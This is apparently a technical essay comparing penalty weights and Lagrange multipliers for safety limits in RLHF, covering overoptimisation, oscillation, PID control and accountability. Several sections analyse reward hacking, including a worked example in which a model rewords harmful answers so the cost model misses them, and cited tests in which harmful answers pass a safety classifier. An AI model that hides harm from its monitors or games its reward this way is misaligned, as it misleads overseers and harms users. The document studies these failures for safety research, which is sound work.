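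In the first experiment, harmful answers earn more reward, perhaps because a new reward model gives higher scores to detailed instructions on any subject. This raises k to 1.25. In the second, avoiding harm becomes easier, perhaps because better training data helps the model distinguish dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. This lowers k to 0.8.

| | Before | Harm more rewarding | Harm cheaper to avoid |
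|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 20: harm | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Weight of 20: usefulness given up | 200 | 160 | 250 |
| Limit of 10: harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit of 10: usefulness given up | 200 | 250 | 160 |
| Limit of 10: multiplier | 20 | 25 | 16 |

In the first experiment, as in the earlier example, harm rises under the fixed weight, but only the multiplier rises under the limit.

When harm becomes cheaper to avoid, the fixed weight brings harm down to 5, while the limit leaves it at 10 and the model keeps 40 more points of usefulness. Under the weight the model even gives up more usefulness than before, since many reductions that used to cost more than 20 points each now cost less. (That last effect depends on the shape of the cost curve.)

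As in the earlier comparison, which result is better depends on how much damage the harm between 5 and 10 does.

### Why progress in safety may not reduce harm

The second experiment is a case of a more general argument:

1. Training finds the most rewarding model that meets the limit.
2. At the limit, slightly more harm would bring slightly more reward.
3. The finished model therefore has exactly as much harm as the limit allows, since a model with less could gain reward by using up the slack.
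4. A cheaper way of avoiding harm makes the limit easier to meet but doesn't move it.
5. So if slightly more harm would still bring more reward, harm stays where it was and the whole saving goes into reward.

The first premise is the weakest in practice. Beaver-v1, for example, finished far below its threshold on the test prompts. The second premise can also fail, because a new technique might make harmful answers useless for earning reward. Harm would then fall below the limit without a penalty from the multiplier.

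One objection is that the developer can tighten the target. With k at 0.8, a limit of 5 gives the same model as the weight of 20. The multiplier shows when to do this, since its fall from 20 to 16 means that making the model safer now requires giving up less of the main objective. Safe RLHF lowered its threshold from 0 to −3 after the first round.

But someone has to make that decision, and in this example it reduces the model's usefulness by 90 points. With a fixed weight, harm falls even if nobody notices that reducing it now sacrifices less usefulness. A developer could automate the tightening by lowering the limit whenever the multiplier is below 20 and raising it whenever the multiplier is above 20, but that rule would hold the multiplier at 20, which amounts to a fixed weight again. A rule that only lowers the limit would give a harm of 10 in the first experiment and 5 in the second,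 the better result each time. But if k later rose to 1.25, holding harm at 5 would reduce usefulness by 391 points.

Fixed weights also need adjusting. When harmful answers become more rewarding, someone has to raise the weight from 20 to 25 to keep harm at 10. Otherwise harm rises, whereas the problem with leaving a target unadjusted is that harm doesn't fall.

### Holding a reward at the level where it stops helping

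A target creates no pressure to go beyond the stated level, which is useful when the measure is reliable only up to that level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives each reward model its own target to prevent overoptimisation.

GPT-2 was trained on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next line, and two scores compared that line with the original one. METEOR measures the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

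To measure the quality that these scores should track, the researchers averaged six other automatic metrics, three of overlap with the original line and three of variety in the text. They chose this evaluation score because it fell when training pushed METEOR or intent too far, and they did not intend it to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for overoptimisation, but it can't show how common the problem is or whether people would prefer the resulting conversations.

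To find the targets, Moskovitz and colleagues first did ten training runs without a KL penalty, each maximising one of the two scores. The evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the level of the maximised score when the evaluation score peaks the proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best level for one depends on the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both and used its highest point as the targets, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

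They compared three ways of using these levels with two methods that use fixed weights:

| Method | Main objective | Requirement on METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | stay close to the original model | at least the proxy points |
| ξ-PPO | stay close to the original model | exactly the proxy points |
| All-PPO | raise both scores | at most the proxy points |
| PPO-SAT | reduce the squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | none |
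| PPO | raise both scores, with fixed weights | none |

Only All-PPO treats the proxy points purely as upper limits. In μ-PPO they are lower limits, but pressure to raise a score still ends once the score reaches its proxy point, because the main objective is to stay close to the original model. Ordinary PPO also had a target, a KL of 0.5, which it used with Ziegler and colleagues' controller.

Raw multipliers proved unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues passed each one through a function that bounds it. For μ-PPO and All-PPO, a sigmoid kept the resulting weight between 0 and 1. For ξ-PPO, the tanh function kept it between −1 and 1, so that a negative weight could push a score back down. If w₁ and w₂ are the bounded weights, the training signal is

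(2 − w₁ − w₂)·(main objective) + w₁·METEOR + w₂·intent.

Suppose METEOR is too low and has a weight of 0.8, while intent is slightly too high and has a weight of −0.2. Training then raises METEOR, lowers intent a little, and gives the main objective a weight of 1.4.

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the fixed weights were the best from ten trial runs, as many as it took to find the proxy points. μ-PPO let intent climb past its proxy point, which may explain why it finished second. All-PPO did worse than both. Its objective raises the same scores that its limits hold down, and its multipliers swung widely.

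Results depended on where the targets were set. With targets 10% too low, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. With targets 10% too high, training did not optimize the main objective and pushed METEOR and intent past the point where they were useful. Proxy points found for each score separately also worked less well than those found jointly.

Knowing the right target levels made the result depend less on when training stopped. PPO's weights suited runs of 128,000 steps. When the researchers trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO held up better than PPO, but one of its three long runs became unstable after about twice the normal length, and the METEOR score fell below its target.

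Finding the proxy points requires some access to the true measure of quality, which in practice means paying people to judge answers. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of training runs by using a search that adjusts the targets during one longer run. In a test with three reward scores, this search beat PPO with tuned weights while using a third of the total training steps.

### A later test with a learned reward model

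Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tried ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained Alpaca-7B against reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They found the proxy point several times and used the most conservative value.

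Dai and colleagues had to replace the multiplier's tanh function with a cut-off at −1 and 1. Their batches were large, so training took relatively few steps, and with tanh the weight stayed high for too long after the reward had reached its target. Tanh turns a raw multiplier of 3 into a weight of 0.995, and the raw value has to fall to 0.55 before the weight drops to 0.5. The update also shrinks with the slope of tanh, which at 3 is only about 1% of its slope at zero. With the cut-off, a multiplier at the limit can start to fall as soon as the reward passes its target.

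With this change, the reward stayed near its target, but the larger model's score kept changing. The same reward could therefore correspond to better or worse answers at different points in training. Dai and colleagues concluded that the reward alone may not show when overoptimisation begins. ξ-PPO was also unstable in their tests, and its answers varied unpredictably in length.

They were testing ξ-PPO as a rival to their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully. But another of their measurements supports the conclusion. They paired the trained model's answers with the original model's and checked which answer each reward model scored higher. When the trained model's answers contained only tokens that were plausible in the reward model's training data, the smaller reward model agreed with the larger one about 72% to 76% of the time. When the answers contained other tokens, agreement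 fell to between 58% and 62%. Such answers became more common as training went on, so a proxy point found in one run may not correspond to the same quality in another.

### Harmful answers that pass the safety check

A cost model can also be wrong about harm, so that some harmful answers count as safe and use up none of the allowance.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured how often selecting for high reward produces such answers. They took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They removed the answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe. From the rest, they chose the answer that scored highest on the helpfulness reward model from Safe RLHF. They then used a separate classifier from HarmBench to check whether the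 chosen answer was harmful.

| | 1 answer sampled | 256 answers sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful choices, Safe RLHF's reward model | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Harmful choices, a different reward model (Skywork) | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Every chosen answer had passed the safety check, so the limit held throughout. The increase in harmful choices to 13.4% came from the ranking. With 256 answers, the choice was harmful because no safe answer had passed in only 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but a harmful one scored higher. With the other reward model, this happened in 5.3% of cases.

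Wachi and colleagues also show that a very accurate filter may not be enough. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful but pass the filter and earn more reward than any safe answer. The chance of choosing one of them from N samples is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. The filter's error rate stays the same, but more samples are more likely to include one of its errors.

These experiments selected answers from a fixed model. Training could make the problem worse, because it can teach a model to produce more of the answers the filter misses, but Wachi and colleagues didn't test this. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the trends are more reliable than the exact rates.

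A developer could limit this kind of exploitation directly. *IR³* (2026) estimates which part of a model's reward comes from hacking and uses a multiplier to keep that part below a ceiling. However, the promised guarantee covers only the hacking that the estimate detects, so a model could still gain reward from hacking that it misses.

### Limits met in training but not on new data

A model may also meet its limit on the training data but miss it elsewhere, even when the measure is accurate. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, under standard assumptions, this happens about half the time when the limit is binding. The same is true of a filter whose cut-off exactly meets its limit in a test. More data makes the violations smaller but no less frequent.

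With several limits, the chance of meeting all of them is lower still. If 16 limits each had an independent 50% chance of holding, all 16 would hold about once in 65,000 attempts. A fixed weight leads to the same sampling error, but the developer hasn't stated a level that the model could miss.

Xue and colleagues add a safety margin of about z·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, n is the number of examples, and z depends on the required confidence (1.64 for 95%). At that confidence level, with a standard deviation of 6 and 3,600 examples, the developer would have to aim 0.16 below the limit.

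Flexible models can miss their targets by more on new data than on training data, because they fit accidental features of the training data. Cotter and colleagues found this in a task with business records, which had 16 limits for different regions, some with very few examples. Depending on the method, their constrained classifiers missed the limits by 0 to 0.095 on the training data and by 0.075 to 0.19 on new data. On two larger datasets, training and test performance were much closer.

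In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues propose adjusting the model's parameters on one dataset and the multipliers on another. If the model meets a limit only by fitting chance patterns in the first dataset, it violates the limit on the second and the multiplier rises. There are far fewer multipliers than parameters, so the multipliers are much less likely to fit chance patterns themselves. In their experiments, this method made the limits hold better on new data, although they don't expect it to remove the problem entirely.

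The evidence from language models is mixed. In Chittepu and colleagues' test, Safe RLHF missed its two strictest thresholds on held-out data. They point out that training checks successive versions of a model on the same data, so a version may seem to meet the limit partly by luck. Their method therefore uses a larger safety margin. Latham and Moharrami's policy, trained on 74,000 examples with a single limit, met that limit on 7,000 new examples. Its average helpfulness was −0.6287, slightly better than required. But a learned model produced those scores, so the result doesn't show that people would find the answers helpful enough.

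A larger sample doesn't help if new requests differ in kind from the training data, as the specialist questions put to Claude Fable 5 differed from ordinary sessions.

### What Goodhart's law adds

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people start optimising for it. The law applies to fixed weights as well as targets. A model can lower its measured harm by being less harmful or by writing harmful answers that the cost model misses, and training favours whichever reduces reward less. A weight of 20 and a multiplier of 20 create the same incentive to exploit the cost model.

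The difference is that a multiplier keeps rising until the measurement meets the limit. Return to the model that gives up k·(30 − h)²/2 points of usefulness to reduce true harm to h. Suppose it can also reword harmful answers so that the cost model misses them, and that each unit of harm hidden in this way costs 22 points. The results are then:

| | k = 1 | k = 1.25 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 20: true harm | 10 | 14 | 20 |
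| Weight of 20: measured harm | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Limit of 10: true harm | 10 | 12.4 | 19 |
| Limit of 10: measured harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit of 10: multiplier | 20 | 22 | 22 |

With the fixed weight, hiding a unit of harm loses the model 22 points and avoids a penalty of only 20, so measured harm stays accurate. Under the limit, the multiplier rises to 22 as harm becomes more rewarding. The model then loses no more points by hiding harm than by removing it, so it meets the limit partly by hiding harm. True harm is still slightly lower than under the fixed weight, but the developer measures harm at 10 when it is really 19.

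A high enough fixed weight can cause the same problem. With k at 1 and a weight of 23, the model would reduce true harm to 8 and hide all 8, so measured harm would be zero. The limit of 10 avoids this because its multiplier stops at 20. A target therefore creates more pressure to exploit the measure when its limit is harder to meet.

The developer may not get a warning from the multiplier either. Without hidden harm, it would reach 40 at k = 2, a clear sign that the limit had become hard to meet. With hidden harm, it stops at 22, the same value as at k = 1.25. To detect the difference, the developer needs a measure of harm not used in training, such as human review or a separate classifier.

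## Whether targets make training easier to tune and more stable

A developer who states a target no longer has to find the weight by hand, which should make training easier to tune. Training won't necessarily be more stable, because a weight that keeps changing can cause other problems. The evidence on tuning comes from small, controlled experiments, and most of the evidence on stability comes from simulated robots.

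### Searching for a weight by hand

Ramirez and colleagues measured the work involved with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They wanted at most half of its connections to be active, so they put a penalty weight on the active share. They first tried two extreme weights, then kept trying the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) until the share was within one percentage point of 50%. The search took seven complete training runs:

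| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A multiplier can meet the same limit in one run. However, all seven networks reached at least 99.96% training accuracy, including the one with only a quarter of its connections active. The search was necessary to get a particular size, but these figures are not evidence that missing that size hurt performance.

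In their other experiment, a target did affect accuracy. The task was to sort 400 points on a plane into two equal classes with a straight line, while keeping the average predicted probability of one class at 70% or more. Only half the points belong to that class, so the requirement conflicts with accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a multiplier. Some of the results were:

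| Value | As a weight: average probability | As a weight: accuracy | As a step size: average probability | As a step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 50.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 96.3% |
| 0.00215 | 50.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

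Training came within a percentage point of the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, but with none of the 20 penalty weights. The closest weight overshot by five points and gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% at the target.

The five step sizes that failed were zero, which never changes the multiplier, and four very small ones. With a step size of 0.0001 and a shortfall of about 0.2, the 10,000 updates in a run raise the multiplier to only 0.2, but it needed to reach 1.83. Training for longer would fix this, but not a badly chosen weight.

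Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that reaches the target. The multiplier's final value of 1.83 lies in that range, and a developer who kept trying geometric midpoints would test 1.47 and then 1.78. The experiment therefore shows that a target can save several runs, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that works. The ten-point difference in accuracy also depends on how coarse the search was.

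Adjusting the multiplier takes little extra computing. In five timed runs of each kind, the median time rose by 5.2% on the classification task (from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds) and by 1.6% on the digit task (from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes). Avoiding even one run would save more time than the adjustment adds.

In both tasks, the algorithm could calculate the limited quantity exactly at every update. This is an important advantage over RLHF, which has to estimate harm or KL from a sample of answers. However, searching over weights takes far more compute with a language model, and a weight found for one model may not suit the next. Zhu and colleagues, for example, had to raise APA's KL weight tenfold for a different model.

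### Settings that come with the multiplier

A multiplier needs a starting value and a step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that these methods are sensitive to both. The policy may earn little reward if either is too large, and may break its limit if they are too small. Users often struggle to find a compromise, and developers make much the same complaint about penalty weights.

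*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) also reports that results are highly sensitive to the multiplier, and that update rules behave differently depending on how strict the cost limit is. A step size that works with one limit may therefore need changing for another.

Ramirez and colleagues argue that tuning a penalty weight is still different from tuning a step size, because a poor weight defines the wrong problem, while a poor step size only leads to a bad solution to the right one. This distinction helps a developer diagnose a failure, because comparing the result with the stated level shows whether the run missed it. It is less helpful if the developer can do only one run, since either mistake can produce an unusable model.

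### Why multipliers oscillate

Suppose the only requirement is that x should equal zero, and the main objective doesn't depend on x at all. The expression L is then just xλ. If both quantities take steps of 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

x ← x − 0.1·λ

λ ← λ + 0.1·x.

The example starts with x = 1 and λ = 0. While x is positive, λ grows and pushes x down. After about 16 steps x reaches zero, but λ is then at its peak of about 1.08, so x keeps falling below zero. Once x is negative, λ starts to fall, but by the time λ reaches zero, x is well below its target.

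Squaring the two new values and adding them gives 1.01·(x² + λ²), because the cross terms cancel. The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or 0.5%, at every step. It doubles in about 139 steps, while x and λ complete a cycle every 63 steps. Reducing the step size to 0.01 lowers the growth per cycle from 37% to 3%. If x responds to the new value of λ instead of the old one, the cycles stop growing but continue indefinitely.

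Most training problems are less extreme than this. Stooke and colleagues build on an older analysis that compares training with an object on a spring. The violation pulls the model back towards its limit, and the curvature of the objective acts as friction. With an objective such as (x − 3)², this friction makes the oscillations die away. The flat objective has no friction, and in the earlier cosine example the friction is negative.

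In RLHF, the KL penalty provides curvature if we treat the policy's probabilities as directly adjustable. But Li and colleagues, who use the same kind of flat example in their work on last-iterate convergence, point out that the standard guarantee also requires curvature in the multiplier λ, and L is always linear in λ. Nor does curvature in the probabilities guarantee curvature in a network's parameters. The flat example is thus a worst case, but the KL penalty doesn't rule out oscillation.

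The consequences depend on what is being trained. A robot that learns on real hardware may damage something each time its cost rises above the limit, but a chatbot's developer can discard the intermediate versions, so the point in the cycle where training stops is what matters.

### Damping with PID control

A proportional term damps the oscillation by making the weight respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. In the flat example, the weight on x becomes λ + K_P·x, where λ is the accumulated part:

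| K_P | Path | Distance from the solution, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | spirals outwards | grows 0.5% a step |
| 1 | spirals inwards | shrinks 4.6% a step |
| 2 | no oscillation | shrinks 10% a step |
| 10 | no oscillation | shrinks 1% a step |
| 25 | x changes sign at every step | grows 50% a step |

With K_P at 1 or 2, the weight starts to fall as soon as x does, before x reaches zero. With K_P at 10, the response is so strong that x stays close to −λ/10, and x and λ then move slowly towards zero. With K_P at 25, each correction is larger than the error it is meant to remove.

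Stooke and colleagues tested PID control, which also has a derivative term, in Safety Gym. In these simulated tasks, robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and touching a hazard adds to a robot's cost. With the plain multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments.

Raising the multiplier's step size made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. Adding a proportional term, with coefficient K_P, avoided this trade-off over a wide range of step sizes. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a K_P of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation at any step size above 0.0001, and reward stayed fairly high at any step size below 0.1.

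Stooke and colleagues also added up all the violations during training. The proportional term reduced this total in all four environments they compared when the step size was below 0.1. With the four-legged robot, it also achieved combinations of high reward and low cost that the plain multiplier did not reach at any step size they tried. Damping therefore makes the step size easier to choose and training steadier. In a further test, the derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the rise in cost near the limit.

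Other researchers have not always seen this benefit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both methods earned an average reward of 2.91. PID control had a lower average cost, 13.72 compared with 16.65, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64 for the plain multiplier. On another task, neither method converged. The paper made the comparison to support a rival method, but the tuning makes the result hard to dismiss.

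Researchers are still redesigning the update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates whatever is disturbing the cost and compensates for it. The paper reports less oscillation than with PID control, though only in simulation. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that L is linear in λ, so for any given policy, the λ that makes L largest is either zero or the highest value allowed. An algorithm that always chose that λ would switch between the two. They change the multiplier's objective so that a value in between can be best. Their policies met the limit on average cost in all six settings.

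### The augmented Lagrangian

Mathematicians had a remedy for oscillation long before anyone applied PID control to multipliers. The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In the flat example it is

λ·x + (c/2)·x².

The penalty term λx + (c/2)x² has slope λ + c·x in x, which is the weight that proportional control produces when K_P equals c. The squared part adds the curvature that the main objective lacks.

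Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that the two methods produce the same sequence of models when a quantity must equal a stated level, provided that their settings and starting points match. This holds for Adam, the optimiser most developers use, and for plain gradient steps. When the quantity has only an upper limit, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the rule against negative multipliers at different points, but both methods can settle at the same solutions.

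The equivalence gives PI control (the proportional and integral parts) a convergence guarantee that it previously lacked. If a solution is strictly better than the permitted settings around it and meets some standard regularity conditions, training that starts close to it will converge to it, given enough damping and small enough steps. The plain multiplier can't reach some of these solutions, including one in the cosine example.

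Enough damping also removes oscillation near the solution, but too much makes the problem ill-conditioned (some directions need much smaller steps than others), which slows progress, as in the row for K_P = 10. The right amount depends on the solution, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing schedules from the older method, such as increasing the damping whenever violations stop shrinking fast enough.

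The equivalence requires one model update per multiplier update, but in RLHF, PPO usually updates the policy several times on each batch. After the first of those updates, the proportional term is out of date and the algorithm is minimising the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed weight. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend adding the squared penalty explicitly in such cases, because its slope changes with every policy update.

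### Getting the last model right

In the flat example, the solution is at zero. Over the 63 steps of the first full cycle, x and λ average within 0.06 of it, although the pair is never less than 1 away. Standard guarantees often cover only this kind of average, not the last model.

Optimistic updates address this by using a forecast of the other variable in each step instead of its current value. The step for x uses twice the current λ minus the previous λ, which is the value λ would reach if its latest change repeated. The step for λ uses a forecast of x calculated in the same way. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks by 0.5% a step instead of growing by 0.5%.

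Li and colleagues apply this idea to safe RLHF. Each round of their method has two stages:

1. Predict the next policy using the previous multiplier, and the next multiplier using the previous policy.
2. Return to the starting point of the round and make the real updates, using the predicted multiplier for the policy and the predicted policy for the multiplier.

The last policy provably converges to the best one if training can adjust every answer's probability freely. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the reference model gives every answer some probability, and that some policy meets every requirement with a margin. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. The last model ends up within some distance of the best solution, and that distance depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. Averaging policies is therefore unnecessary in principle, but a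 developer can't use this result to predict how close a particular model will get.

### Noisy measurements

Ramirez and colleagues identify noise as one of the main obstacles to using multipliers routinely. Safe RLHF's moving average of costs is one attempt to reduce it.

The proportional and derivative terms that damp oscillation also make the multiplier noisier. If the costs of individual answers have a standard deviation of 6 and each batch contains 64 answers, the batch average has a standard deviation of 0.75. With a step size of 0.01, this noise moves the accumulated part of the multiplier by only about 0.0075 per batch. A proportional term with K_P = 1 adds the full 0.75. A derivative term compares two noisy averages, so its input has a standard deviation of about 1.06.

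Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason. In the example, averaging over ten batches reduces the noise from 0.75 to 0.24 but delays the controller's response to a real change by about five batches. Too much delay can bring the oscillation back, so the amount of smoothing becomes another setting to tune.

### Targets that no model can reach

If no model can meet a target, the violation never disappears and the multiplier λ keeps growing. Suppose the limit on x is 1, but x can't go below 2. Even with x at 2, a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.1 at every step, so it reaches 100 after 1,000 steps. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the main objective would then have a weight of only about 1%. A fixed weight would have left a compromise between the two goals, but training with the growing multiplier gives up almost all usefulness while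 the model still breaks the limit.

Relaxing the limit doesn't help immediately. If the developer raises it to 2.5, the slack is 0.5 and the multiplier falls by 0.05 a step. It takes 2,000 steps to return to zero, and for most of that time the penalty is much too strong. A cap on the multiplier shortens this delay.

Ramirez and colleagues see a constantly growing multiplier as a useful warning that a target may be impossible, but the warning can be false. In their classification task, the multipliers with very small step sizes were still rising when training ended, although the target was reachable. A developer can tell the difference by checking the measured quantity. If it has stopped moving while the multiplier keeps rising, the target is probably out of reach.

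### A fixed weight that acts only on violations

A developer can also keep the target and give up the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* does this with its fixed weight on average cost above the threshold. In the example from the start, with f = (x − 3)² and a limit of 1 on x, this penalty and an ordinary one give:

| Weight | x with an ordinary penalty | x with a penalty on violations only |
|---|---|---|
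| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −2 | 1 |

An ordinary penalty needs a weight of exactly 4. When the penalty applies only to violations, any weight of 4 or more works, so the developer needs only a rough idea of how large the weight must be. A penalty on violations can even solve the cosine example, where a weight of 1.74 is enough for a limit of 0.5. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude such penalties from their criticism of fixed weights because they still include the stated level.

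*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that multipliers make training unstable, guarantee safety only for an average of many policies, and have to be tuned for each prompt. The last claim would be true if every prompt had a separate limit, but the method itself limits average cost, which needs only one multiplier. The paper also says that multiplier methods can't have a comparable guarantee. This is too strong, because *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves bounds on both the lost reward and the violation for a method that uses a multiplier.

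Its own guarantee concerns the policy that scores best under the penalty. If rewards are at most R_max and the weight is at least R_max/ε, this policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and its average cost exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The proof is short:

1. The best policy within the limit pays no penalty, so its score is simply its reward.
2. The policy that scores best under the penalty must match that score. Any penalty only lowers its score, so its reward must be at least as high.
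3. If it exceeded the limit by more than ε, it would lose more than R_max in penalties and its score would be negative.
4. The best policy within the limit has a score of at least zero, so this can't happen.

The last step works only if rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires a weight of 2R_max/ε.

The guarantee also provides little assurance about the model that the researchers trained. They used a weight of 20, which limits the violation to 0.05 only if rewards never exceed 1. The training settings clip scores at 50, and if that is the maximum reward, R_max, the limit rises to 2.5. The cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, so no policy could exceed that limit. The researchers acknowledge that they used a moderate weight without reference to R_max. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the best-scoring policy, a difficulty that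 multiplier methods share.

The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers changed both the cost model and the way of enforcing the limit, so they trained all four combinations to separate the effects. Their new cost model learns directly from safe and unsafe labels, without the rankings that Safe RLHF uses. People then judged the answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers:

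| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed weight on violations | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | fixed weight on violations | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing the multiplier with a fixed weight of 20 raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 points with the old cost model and by 20.5 points with the new one. An outside safety classifier and a separate set of prompts gave the same ranking. This is evidence against the multiplier in Safe RLHF, but the results don't include the average cost each model reached. The fixed weight may have done better because it was steadier, or because it was a stronger penalty than the multiplier ever applied.

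A test of different weights suggests that the strength of the penalty mattered. With an adjustable weight between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all the answers were within the safe range, but many became much less helpful. In theory, raising the weight above the necessary level makes no difference, as in the rows for 6 and 10 above. The loss of helpfulness suggests that the penalty was often active when it should have been off.

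Noise could explain this, because the algorithm calculates average cost separately on each small batch. A few harmful answers in a batch can then trigger the full penalty even if the model meets the limit overall. Another possible cause is the threshold, which the paper lists as −0.4 and −0.5. If those negative values are meant literally, a cost between 0 and 1 is always above the threshold, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would amount to an ordinary penalty weight.

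The researchers chose a weight of 20 by trying several values, and they say the right weight depends on the task. They suggest developing a stable way to adapt it, which would bring back something like a multiplier. The augmented Lagrangian already combines a multiplier with a squared penalty whose coefficient is fixed. For an upper limit, the penalty stops pushing once the model is safely within the limit. By itself, a squared penalty would leave a small violation, like the proportional heater that never quite reaches 20°C. The multiplier removes this violation, so the fixed coefficient doesn't have to be very large.

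## Who chooses the target and who answers for it

A developer who uses a multiplier doesn't have to find the right weight, but someone still has to choose the target, decide how to measure it and check whether the finished model meets it, and often the same company does all three.

### Why stating a level might increase accountability

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalty weights weaken accountability and that stated levels preserve it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

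1. A stated level is a claim about the model, such as "this model gives forbidden answers to at most 5% of harmful requests". The claim is true or false, so people can check it.
2. To relax the requirement, the developer has to change the stated level, which is a visible change.
3. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.
4. People can contest a change that they can see.

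Their example is a classifier that must treat two groups equally. A developer who uses a penalty weight can accept a small gap between the groups in return for higher accuracy, then evaluate the classifier on accuracy alone. If the developer had set a target of zero for the gap, the same classifier would fail to meet it.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a developer can also measure the level that a fixed weight produces, but they object that there is no stated level to compare it with. A developer could state one without changing the training method, by announcing in advance that it won't release a model with a violation rate above 5%. People could check that promise whether training used a weight or a multiplier. The argument therefore supports stating a level more than it supports any particular algorithm.

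A multiplier still makes the promise easier to keep, because training then targets the announced level directly. A developer who uses a fixed weight and misses that level has to pay for another training run or relax the promise.

### Units, disclosure and the choice of measure

The argument assumes that people can understand the stated level. An outsider can't tell how much harm Safe RLHF's threshold of −3 or Llama 2's cut-off of 0.15 allows, because both are scores from the developer's own model. Only someone with the right scoring model and prompts can check claims about these scores. Outsiders can test a violation rate more easily by writing their own harmful requests and counting the forbidden answers.

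If a company keeps its training settings private, the public can't see a threshold change from −3 to −2 any more than a weight change from 20 to 15. Inside the company, a target is more useful than a weight because a manager who knows little about training can understand what it means to raise the permitted violation rate from 5% to 8%, but not what it means to lower a weight by a quarter. If the company published its targets, outsiders could understand them too. They would learn little from a published weight, since its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

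Even a published level doesn't fix the requirement, because the developer can change how it measures the model. Suppose a developer promises a violation rate of at most 5%. Half of its test requests are plainly worded and half try to trick the model. The model gives forbidden answers to 2% of the plain requests and 12% of the tricky ones, so its violation rate is 7% and it fails. Any of these changes would let the same model pass:

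| Change to the measurement | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Make only one request in five a tricky one | 4% |
| Use a classifier that misses 30% of forbidden answers | 4.9% |
| Include an equal number of harmless requests in the average | 3.5% |

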